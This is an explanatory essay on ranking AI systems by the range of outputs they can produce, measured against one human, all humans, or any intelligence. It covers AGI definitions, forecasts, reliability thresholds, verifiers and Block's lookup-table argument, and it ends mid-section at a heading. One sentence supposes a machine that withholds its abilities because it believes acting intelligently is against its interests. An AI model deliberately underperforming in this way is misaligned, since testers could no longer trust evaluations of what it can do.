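# Ranking AI systems by the range of what they can produce, from one human's abilities to any possible intelligence

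## The four tiers and the definitions they put in order

Researchers and forecasters often describe the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with people. One such comparison ranks systems by whose output they can match: that of one person, everyone alive, any intelligence in this universe, or any intelligence in any possible universe. Each of these four tiers includes everything in the tiers below it. No canonical text seems to set out all four together. The ranking puts in order definitions that different authors wrote at different times and for different purposes, including the best-known definitions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

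### What each tier asks for

A system reaches the first tier, one human, when it can produce anything that one given person can. If that person is a bilingual paralegal, for example, the system must be able to write a two-page Spanish summary of an English lease.

The second tier is all living humans. The system has to cover every speciality that anyone now alive has mastered, so it could, for example, write a proof that only five mathematicians in the world could write. If people may also work together, the tier grows to include things like an airliner, which nobody can design alone. The tier includes everything people could do, which is more than they have done so far, so a famous open problem is a poor example of something beyond humanity. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one such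 problem, the Riemann hypothesis. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Nobody would write the long version by hand, but the short one looks like something a patient team might have written.

The third tier covers what any intelligence in this universe could produce, limited only by matter, energy, time and the speed of light. An example would be a complete record of perfect chess play. The rules of chess determine what the record contains, and it is finite, but it is far too large for all living humans to work out, even with all their computers. Physics does not obviously prevent a civilisation with vastly more hardware from producing it.

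The fourth tier, any intelligence in any possible universe, also removes the physical limits. For example, perfect play at the board game Go on a board a million lines wide has a finite solution, but as far as anyone knows, finding it would take more steps than all the matter in this universe could carry out. An intelligence in a larger universe could find it.

Some limits may hold even in the top tier. An output is *computable* if some computer program can work it out in a finite number of steps. The standard way to make this exact is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Given enough time, a Turing machine can work out anything an ordinary computer can, but no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Whether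 the top tier includes outputs that are not computable depends on what counts as a possible universe.

### Terms, and some rival rankings

Here, a *task* is a request and a rule that says which outputs are acceptable. "Write a poem" is not a complete task until someone says which poems are acceptable. *Scope* is how many different tasks a system can do, and *proficiency* is how well it does a given task. The *reference class* is the person, group or set of intelligences we compare the system with, and each higher tier has a larger reference class.

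A system can be highly proficient at a task and still have a narrow scope. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), also from Google DeepMind, rates it above the world's top scientists at this task. But AlphaFold cannot summarise a lease, for example, and it sits below the first tier on a ladder of scope.

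*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans over a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which humans and which tasks. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, lists six in a 2026 essay, with quite different requirements. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is an AI system with abilities well beyond those of humans, and some definitions require it to surpass large organisations of humans.

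Other rankings use a different yardstick altogether:

- By proficiency: how well the system performs, which Morris and colleagues grade in percentiles of skilled adults.
- By autonomy: how far the system can, in the words of Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, "operate without external guidance".
- By economic effect: how much the system changes the world, as in "transformative AI", which on the definition that AISafety.info takes from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky has at least the impact of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.
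- By inner process: what goes on inside, as in the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind in the sense that people do.

A system can rank high on one of these and low on another. An employer may give a very capable model little autonomy, and a law may keep it off the market, so that it has no economic effect. Morris and colleagues therefore argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system could do, regardless of whether it is deployed. They also exclude inner process, arguing that there is no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness. The ladder of tiers follows them on both counts. As a result, a system's tier is a poor guide to its effects, since a model that nobody is allowed to run could rank very high.

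### Where the words came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Morris and colleagues record is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 article on military technologies. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could be used almost anywhere in industry or war that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition combines inner process (the likeness to a brain) with scope (the range of operations).

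The phrase seems to have had little effect until the early 2000s, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg began using it. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term, credits them with coining it in 2002; Morris and colleagues say only that they popularized it, in 2001. Goertzel needed a book title and wanted a name that would distinguish the work from "narrow" AI, meaning programs that each did one thing, such as playing backgammon. Legg and Goertzel used AGI to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Goertzel's fuller definition also required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built.

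Later authors mostly dropped the requirements for self-understanding and kept those for performance. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no mention of humans, and built a mathematical measure on that definition. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, proposed tracking progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. According to jasmi.news, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were endorsing AGI by 2011 as the emerging term for "real" AI.

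Bostrom also supplied the usual definition of superintelligence, the next term up, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He saw human-level AI as a stage on the way to superintelligence and thought the greatest dangers came after that stage.

The table places eight published definitions on the ladder.

| Definition | What it asks for | Place on the ladder | Wording from |
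|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Goertzel, AGI (2001) | Does the cognitive tasks that people can typically do | One human | Morris and colleagues |
| Murray Shanahan, AGI (2015) | Can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human | One human | Morris and colleagues |
| Gubrud, AGI (1997) | Usable nearly anywhere in industry or war that needs human intelligence | Between one human and all living humans | Morris and colleagues |
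| OpenAI's charter, AGI (2018) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Between one human and all living humans | Morris and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, AGI | Shows all the cognitive capabilities that humans can | All living humans | Toner |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI (2024) | Outperforms every human on a wide range of tasks | Above all living humans, taken one at a time | Morris and colleagues |
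| Bostrom, superintelligence | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Above all living humans | AISafety.info |
| Legg and Hutter, universal intelligence | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Any intelligence in any possible universe | jasmi.news |

Five of the eight definitions are definitions of AGI, and they span the full range from the first tier to the second. Legg now distinguishes between minimal and full AGI. None of the eight fits squarely in the third tier. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets a minimum but no maximum, so it could cover anything from a system just above humanity to one at the limit of what physics permits.

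### Different bars, different dates

The spread of definitions matters because people use these words in forecasts. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who joins, runs two questions on AGI. In late October 2026 the median forecast for the first "weakly general AI system" was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the "first general AI system" the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036.

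The two questions set different tests. Metaculus first posed the weaker one under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), score 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen in under 100 hours of play. These four tasks, which the question describes as easy for "a typical college-educated human", cover only a small part of the first tier.

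According to a prediction-market copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, the system must do things that "at least some humans" can do. The question's Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and has judges who are told to ask difficult questions. Changing the standard from a typical graduate to "at least some humans" moves it toward the second tier, and the median forecast date for the harder question is three years later than for the easier one.

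*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave a panel of specialists a much stricter definition of AGI. The system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is close to the second tier, but it doesn't require matching the very best people in each field. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that the event happens, the expert figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

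The difference in the bar doesn't explain the whole gap between 2027 and 2050, because the forecasters differ too. It is cleaner to compare two forecasts by the same people. In the same survey, the panel that gave the 2050 date also predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. So the same people gave dates about twenty years apart for a demanding milestone in one field and for near-complete coverage of office work.

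The late dates may well be too late. While the survey was still open, METR, the organisation behind the software-task measure, published a new result that already fell within the range the median expert and superforecaster had predicted for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported the same pattern on a hard coding benchmark in an earlier round. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. We can infer from these short-range misses on particular tests that a forecast of 2050 should be earlier, but not by how much.

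The Metaculus dates also have problems. According to The Decoder, the median forecast for weak AGI in mid-2023 was January 2026, down from October 2042 a year earlier. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds the harder question's criteria too strict because they require general robotic skills, which lag behind the rest, and too loose because they don't require long projects or new scientific ideas.

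Metaculus forecasters also expect 28.1 months to pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Counted from September 2027, that gives January 2030, which is puzzling because it is ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and the robotics requirement may explain some of the discrepancy. But like many critics of such questions, I guess that some forecasters are responding to the word in the title rather than the criteria.

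The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?") that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to settle in a year's time whether the prediction came true. It is roughly the median view by the weaker Metaculus test, but an extreme one by the Forecasting Research Institute's.

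### Toner's case against the word

Toner argues that AGI has stopped being a useful term for this reason. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud, which is easy to point at from far away. In the early 2000s, every definition of AGI was so far from the narrow programs of the day that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. People could also assume that progress would be smooth, in which case a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time.

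AI progress has been uneven, with systems very strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder. Today's best systems therefore meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. In one conversation, one person can use "AGI" to mean an existing chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious machine built like a brain.

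She wants people to name the milestone they care about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She is willing to keep "superintelligence" for now, because it is still far enough away for the word to pick out something distinct. One reader replied beneath the essay that this word is already losing its clear meaning too. The reader remembered when AGI plainly meant AI that could do everything the average human can do, and ASI meant AI that could do everything humanity can do. Those definitions nearly match the first two tiers.

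Anyone who names a tier has to say whose output is the standard, but a system's abilities can still be uneven. A system that writes proofs only five living mathematicians could write, but fails at an errand any adult could run, has not reached even the first tier. A forecast of when it will reach that tier may depend almost entirely on when it will be able to run the errand.

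## What it means to be able to produce an output

Every tier depends on what a system "can produce", and taken literally, that phrase would put a very simple program in the top tier. The program lists every possible text, starting with all texts of one character, then all texts of two characters, and so on without end. Every finite text eventually appears, including every proof, poem and contract that any mind could write. The program even seems to solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do, because for any given program the list contains both "it halts" and "it never halts", and one of them is right.

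### Random typing

A machine that hits keys at random can also produce any text. If it has 27 equally likely keys (the letters and a space), the chance that its next 100 keystrokes match a given sentence of 100 characters is 27⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴³. Because this chance isn't zero, the sentence will appear with probability one if the machine types forever.

The chosen text almost certainly won't appear in this universe. Suppose there were one such machine for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons in the observable universe, and each had typed a billion 100-character texts every second since the Big Bang. The chance that any of them would have typed the chosen text by now is about 3 in 10³⁷.

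Even if one of the machines typed a useful proof quickly, someone would still have to recognise it among the gibberish, without any help from the machine.

### Four conditions

A usable definition adds four conditions. The system must respond to a request by handing over one output. The output must be acceptable under the task's rule. It must arrive within a *budget* b, which covers the time, computation, tools and help that the system may use. And all this must happen with probability at least p, the *reliability threshold*. The range of a system S is then:

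A system S can produce an output for a task if, given the request and a budget b, it returns an acceptable output with probability at least p. The range of S, written R(S), is the set of all such tasks.

A system S reaches a tier when its range, R(S), contains the whole range of that tier's reference class. The program that lists every text fails this test because it never selects one answer, and the random typist fails because its chance of success on any task of interest is far below p. A program that always prints "yes" has some tasks in its range, perhaps including a few famous open questions, but it reaches no tier because its range doesn't cover everything in any reference class's range.

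The rule for acceptable outputs needs care, since a reply can fit the words of a request but miss its purpose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The largest known prime at the time was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Anyone could seem to beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1", which describes exactly one number, certainly a prime. Aaronson suggests that this doesn't count as knowing a larger prime because nobody has a method proven to compute the number's digits efficiently.

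The rule is harder to write for everyday work. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, imagines machines that replace every hairdresser and give slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If the rule requires equally good haircuts, machines could take over the whole trade and still fail. But if buyers only have to prefer the machine's product to the human one, many existing machines already pass.

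Whether a system can produce an output also depends on the budget. AI Impacts asks whether a system is at human level if it does everything a person does but costs ten billion dollars a year. It answers that two definitions are useful: human level at any cost, which matters for how people will react to such a system, and human level at human cost, which matters for jobs.

This example shows how b and p change the result. A paralegal and two systems attempt three tasks. The paralegal has one hour per task, and the systems have either one hour or ten. The numbers are invented probabilities of success.

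| Task | Paralegal, 1 hour | System A, 1 hour | System A, 10 hours | System B, 1 hour | System B, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a lease | 95% | 97% | 98% | 85% | 99% |
| Find where two contracts conflict | 90% | 92% | 93% | 60% | 96% |
| Arrange a hearing by phone | 92% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 91% |

If these three tasks were all that mattered, the systems would reach the paralegal's tier in the following cases.

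| Threshold p | System A, 1 hour | System A, 10 hours | System B, 1 hour | System B, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 93% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 99% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everything passes at a 50% threshold, but only B with ten hours passes at 90%, because A is poor on the phone and extra time hardly helps it. The choice of threshold matters in practice, since published measures of AI ability use thresholds as far apart as 50% and 80%.

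The last two rows look wrong because a stricter threshold can make a tier easier to reach. When the threshold rises from 90% to 93%, A qualifies again, because the paralegal is now too unreliable at two of the tasks for them to count as part of her range. At 99% her range is empty, so a program that does nothing would match it. One solution is to require a system to pass at every threshold, which means being at least as reliable as the paralegal on each task. Neither system manages that, though B with ten hours falls short by only one percentage point on the phone task. Another solution is to define the paralegal's range at a modest threshold, such as 50%, and then measure how reliably a system covers it.

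### Generating many answers and checking them

A bigger budget is most useful when answers are easy to check. Suppose a system gives an acceptable answer in a fraction q of its attempts, and a perfect checker identifies those answers. After k attempts, the chance that the system has found an acceptable answer is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The extra attempts bring the task within the system's range, even though the system is no better at generating answers. They don't help the random typist in practice, because its q is 10⁻¹⁴³ and no physically possible budget is large enough.

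For example, Aaronson explains that a computer can check a formal proof line by line in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the proof's length, while finding the proof may take far longer. Nobody knows whether finding a proof has to be so much harder than checking it. This question is the P versus NP problem. If P equals NP, a program could find a proof of reasonable length in a reasonable time whenever one exists.

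*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how much a language model's score depends on having a checker to identify its correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempted each problem in a set of mathematics questions many times. At least one answer was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and on 98.44% with 10,000. The model would get these scores with a perfect checker. Without one, the researchers tried selecting the most common answer and using a second model to score the candidates. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement with either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model had written a correct answer to almost every problem, but these methods selected a wrong one on more than half of them.

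Voting stops improving accuracy because more attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts is almost always wrong, which is worse than a single attempt. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that this is the usual situation outside a few fields. Programmers can run code against tests, mathematicians can give a proof to a proof assistant, and examiners can use an answer key, but most requests come with no reliable check.

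A result in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point without statistics about models. A generator picks at random from a set of options, all but one of which are sound. Its samples look the same whichever option is bad, so identifying that option requires information from another source, even if the number of samples is unlimited.

Checkers also differ in whether they can judge unfinished work. If a checker only accepts or rejects whole texts, the random typist needs about 10¹⁴³ tries on average to produce its text of 100 characters. If the checker marks each correct character, and the typist keeps those and retypes the rest, about 140 rounds are enough, though the checker must already have the text. Aaronson describes a similar gap in reply to the creationist claim that evolution is like a tornado assembling a 747 in a junkyard. The expected number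 of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, but the number of steps simulated evolution takes to find interesting solutions often grows much more slowly.

Real checkers make mistakes, and extra attempts can't correct them. If a fraction q of a system's answers are right, and a checker passes all of those and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are right is q / (q + (1 − q)f), regardless of the number of attempts. With q and f both at 1%, only about half of the passing answers are right. A better generator, with q at 10%, would raise the share to 92% with the same checker.

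Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling on two sets of programming problems whose tests catch only some errors. They concluded that no amount of resampling would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they counted the harm done by wrong programs that pass the tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Rerunning the same checker may not help much either, since it can repeat its mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore estimates how strongly errors are correlated before dividing a budget between new answers and further checks.

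### Block's lookup table

The four conditions depend only on a system's outputs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can keep up its side of a typed conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. This thought experiment is a good test of any definition based only on outputs.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a very large team that records every one in which the machine's side makes sense throughout. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. The machine's replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers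 did all the thinking.

Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. The tiers don't depend on that idea. Someone can agree with Block that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster and still say that, if it existed, it would match a person at an hour of typed conversation.

The thought experiment raises the question of whose work counts. Block describes Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other. The budget answers this question because it covers help as well as time. Without the grandmasters, Jones's range includes only the chess that Jones can play alone.

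The lookup table is a less clear case, because its help came before the conversation started. If b includes the resources used in preparation, the machine requires an enormous amount, but if b includes only the resources used to run it, the team's work doesn't count. The same choice arises for any AI system that takes many resources to train and few to use, and the same rule has to apply to every system in a comparison.

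An obvious objection is that the machine is too big to exist. Block's rough estimate is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed longer messages and about 50 exchanges, and estimated more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could handle.

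He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, which is about 17 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. Even if every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across) could hold one bit, a table the size of the universe would cover only 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times larger in radius, the table would cover only 0.6 seconds more. The speed of light lowers the limit to 27 seconds, because replies from distant parts of the table would arrive too late. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover 5.6 seconds.

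The first of Block's two replies is that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so the machine only has to be logically possible. That is reasonable for a claim about what a word means, but it is a weak objection to a ranking of systems that people might build. The reply matters more for the top tier, because a larger universe, or one with infinitely divisible matter, might have room for the table.

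Block's other reply is that programmers could shrink the table with a smaller vocabulary and some conversational tricks. McDermott objects that even storing the judge's name and inserting it where needed is a little ordinary AI programming, and that once a program has enough of these shortcuts to fit in the universe, nobody can call it trivial without examining them. I think McDermott is right, because the toaster comparison depends on the machine only looking things up.

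McDermott also questions whether even the full table must be unintelligent. Suppose cognitive science produces a working computer model of a person's mind. An automatic process could, in principle, run the model on every possible input and store its replies, without a team of writers. The table would then be an optimised version of the model. Anyone who says that the model thinks would need a reason to say that the table does not.

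Aaronson points out that a finite table is computable, so a computer could in principle pass an hour's conversation test, whereas no computer can solve the stopping problem. Only a lack of computing resources could prevent it from passing. One could speculate that every program able to pass needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table does. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this and sees little hope of proving it with current mathematics.

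Some AI researchers would exclude the table by requiring a system to avoid exponential growth. Block answers that this could exclude people too, since human brains may also use methods that work on the tasks they meet but would become impractical on longer ones. Setting a fixed limit on resources avoids this problem, because a method is acceptable if it stays within the limit for the task at hand, even if it would exceed the limit on longer tasks.

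### Ability now, ability to learn, and test results

A system that can't do a task today may still be able to learn it. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) distinguishes "immediate" intelligence, which is choosing good actions now, from "cumulative" intelligence, which adds learning over a lifetime. Rosenbloom notes that most machine learning finishes before the system is put to use, so it only approximates cumulative intelligence. Published definitions of AGI differ in the same way, with Legg and Goertzel's based on doing tasks and Shanahan's on learning them.

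In the formal definition, whether a system can produce an output depends largely on its budget. A paralegal who knows no Portuguese can't summarise a Portuguese lease in an hour. Given three years and a teacher, she can learn the language and write the summary, so the task is in her range with that budget. Two systems with the same range at one hour may therefore have very different ranges at three years.

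Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, gains nothing from the extra time. When critics objected that it couldn't discuss recent events, Block replied that a castaway who had been out of touch for 25 years couldn't either, but might still be intelligent. The castaway could catch up by reading newspapers, though, while the table wouldn't change until somebody rewrote it. Anyone who claims that a system matches a person should therefore specify whether the claim covers an afternoon's work or a career.

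Test results are only evidence of a system's range. A system may fail because the request was unclear or a tool was missing, and it may pass by luck. For example, a system that succeeds only 75% of the time will get a perfect score on about one in 18 tests of ten attempts each. To be 95% confident that a system's true success rate is at least 90%, a tester needs 29 successes in a row.

Block distinguishes a *disposition*, what a system will do when it gets a certain input, from a *capacity*, what it would do if its internal state were also right. A paralysed person may have the capacity to answer a question without the disposition, and so may a machine that believes acting intelligently is against its interests. R(S) is meant to describe capacity, but a test shows only what the system does.

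A system doesn't have the capacity to do everything it might do after some change. In Block's example, Jimmy Carter could have borne children if surgeons had given him a womb, but it doesn't follow that the actual Carter had the capacity to do so. Similarly, testers who retrain a system until it passes have found out what it could learn. If they only reword a request or add a calculator, they are still finding out what the same system can do with given resources.

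## Matching one human

The test for the first tier is exact once someone names the person a system has to match. But definitions of AGI usually describe only a kind of person, such as a typical adult or a skilled one, and the kind chosen changes what a system has to do.

### Which human?

Take the task of summarising an English lease in Spanish. Different reference classes ask for very different things:

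| The human | What the system must do with the lease |
|---|---|
| Typical adult, out of everyone alive | Nothing, because most adults don't know both languages |
| Typical adult who knows both languages | Write a rough summary, which may miss legal points |
| Typical bilingual paralegal | Write a summary that a law office can use |
| Bilingual paralegal in the top tenth | Write one with few mistakes, even for an unusual lease |
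| One named paralegal | Write whatever she could, and do everything else she can do |

Only the last row describes a whole person. A phrase like "the typical adult" usually sets a standard for one task at a time, and a system that meets it on every task does something most people can't. Suppose psychologists test a population on ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. But people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 reaches the median on all ten. One person in ten billion would reach the 90th percentile on all ten if the abilities were unrelated, and about one in 620 would with the same correlation.

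How hard it is to match a person also depends on that person's training, tools and time. Most people can't play chess, but most could learn to play passably in a month. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It may be more useful to compare the car with a person who has driver-assistance technology than with a person who has none, because buyers would otherwise get a car with some of that technology.

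Allowing a lot of time for training creates a problem. A paralegal could learn Portuguese, bookkeeping, or plumbing in three years, so each is in her three-year range, but she couldn't learn hundreds of trades in that time. A system that had to match everything in her range would need more skills than she could ever have at once.

### Yampolskiy's argument that humans are not general

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that lets the public try its new AI. The system can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that it has built a human-level AI, and that most people can't do these things either.

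Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses the story to distinguish human-level AI from AGI. By his definition, an agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Some agents can learn tasks that no human can, so humans are not general, and a system that only matches them isn't an AGI.

As evidence that humans cannot learn some tasks, Yampolskiy cites things that narrow programs could already do in 2020, such as estimating someone's age from a photograph of the retina or recovering a password from the sound of typing. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut an infant's fibres and reconnected them in a fixed but random order, LeCun says, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, although no information would be missing. More generally, Yampolskiy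 suggests calculating how long a task would take to learn at human speed. If it would take more than 120 years, no human can learn it.

He concludes that human-level AI is at most equal to AGI, and that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Most of this follows from his definition of "general", which puts AGI in the third tier or higher. Legg and Goertzel wanted a machine that could do what people typically can, and they could accept all his examples without changing their minds about AGI. His argument is a good reason not to use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably, but it doesn't establish which meaning of AGI is preferable.

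The evidence also depends on what tools and how much time the person has. Yampolskiy compares AI with people who have no computers, and says that simple calculators wouldn't help them much. But an ordinary computer would help a great deal. For example, a doctor can estimate age from a retina with the right software, which people wrote. Some thinkers even think humans are universal learners who could in principle understand anything. The first tier doesn't depend on whether they're right, because one person working without help for one lifetime can do only a small share of what other people can do.

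A system also doesn't have to copy human limits to reach this tier. The imaginary product that can't multiply would qualify if it could do everything else its chosen human can, and so would a version that multiplies perfectly.

### Definitions that most people would fail

Other critics object that nearly every human would fail many definitions of AGI. Yampolskiy quotes Wikipedia's definition from July 2020, which requires the capacity to understand or learn "any intellectual task that a human being can". If "a human being" means whichever human is best at each task, no human has ever met the standard. People have also proposed that an AGI should be able to replace more than half of all jobs, write a bestseller from a one-paragraph prompt, or beat a human lawyer in court, though very few humans could do any of these.

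The critics say a definition of general intelligence is flawed if it excludes people, who are the usual example of it. They want one that includes at least the average adult. They also worry that a genius-level standard will skew public debate by making AGI look distant even as systems match one ordinary human ability after another.

The jobs test shows how much these standards depend on the details. Someone might claim that she could do more than half of the world's jobs with three weeks' training for each, because so many people work as cashiers, cleaners and assemblers. This is plausible if we count workers and let her learn one job at a time. It is much less plausible if we count job titles, and false if she has to be ready for all of them on the same day.

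The usual reply is that people don't want to know about output at the level of an average adult. A firm hires an accountant to do its accounts because the average adult can't do them. Forecasters predicting effects on science or employment have the same reason to ask about experts, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute used the 90th-percentile professional. Most of the dangers people associate with AGI would also require skills that few humans have.

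This is a good reason to forecast expert output, but not to call that output general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for one that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They think some other important kinds of AI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, could arrive before or after AGI.

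### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues grade performance in six levels rather than setting a single threshold. They also divide systems into narrow ones, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, and general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the last column date from September 2023, so they are a poor guide to current systems.

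| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
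| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent" much harder to reach than it sounds. To be at the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, a system needs Finnish as good as a typical Finnish speaker's, tax advice as good as a typical tax adviser's, and comparable ability in a great many other skills. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits several older definitions of AGI, including Legg's and Shanahan's, but it requires a far wider range of skills than any one person has.

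The levels also don't specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. The failed tasks could still matter a great deal. A system that passed 95% of a thousand tasks would fail 50, which might include every task that involves making a phone call. Morris and colleagues ask whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, but don't settle the question. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

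Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the division into narrow and general. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasters need to know the degree to judge a system's likely effects. They propose a scale that starts at zero, for a system that can't do any task, and then has five levels:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game. AlphaGo is here.
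- G.2: a set of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving car is here.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are here.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain.

The objection is fair to the table in Morris and colleagues' paper, which has only two columns, though their text describes generality as a range of tasks. Unlike the older scale, the new one separates a Go program from a self-driving car. It is less helpful for chatbots, since it gives ChatGPT-3.5 the same grade as a much stronger model that can use tools.

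It also has no clear place for one human. An ordinary adult belongs at G.4 if domains are as broad as "linguistic" and "logical", because the adult works in most of them, but at G.3 if domains are as narrow as tax law and marine biology. No single person reaches G.5, which belongs to the tier of all living humans.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

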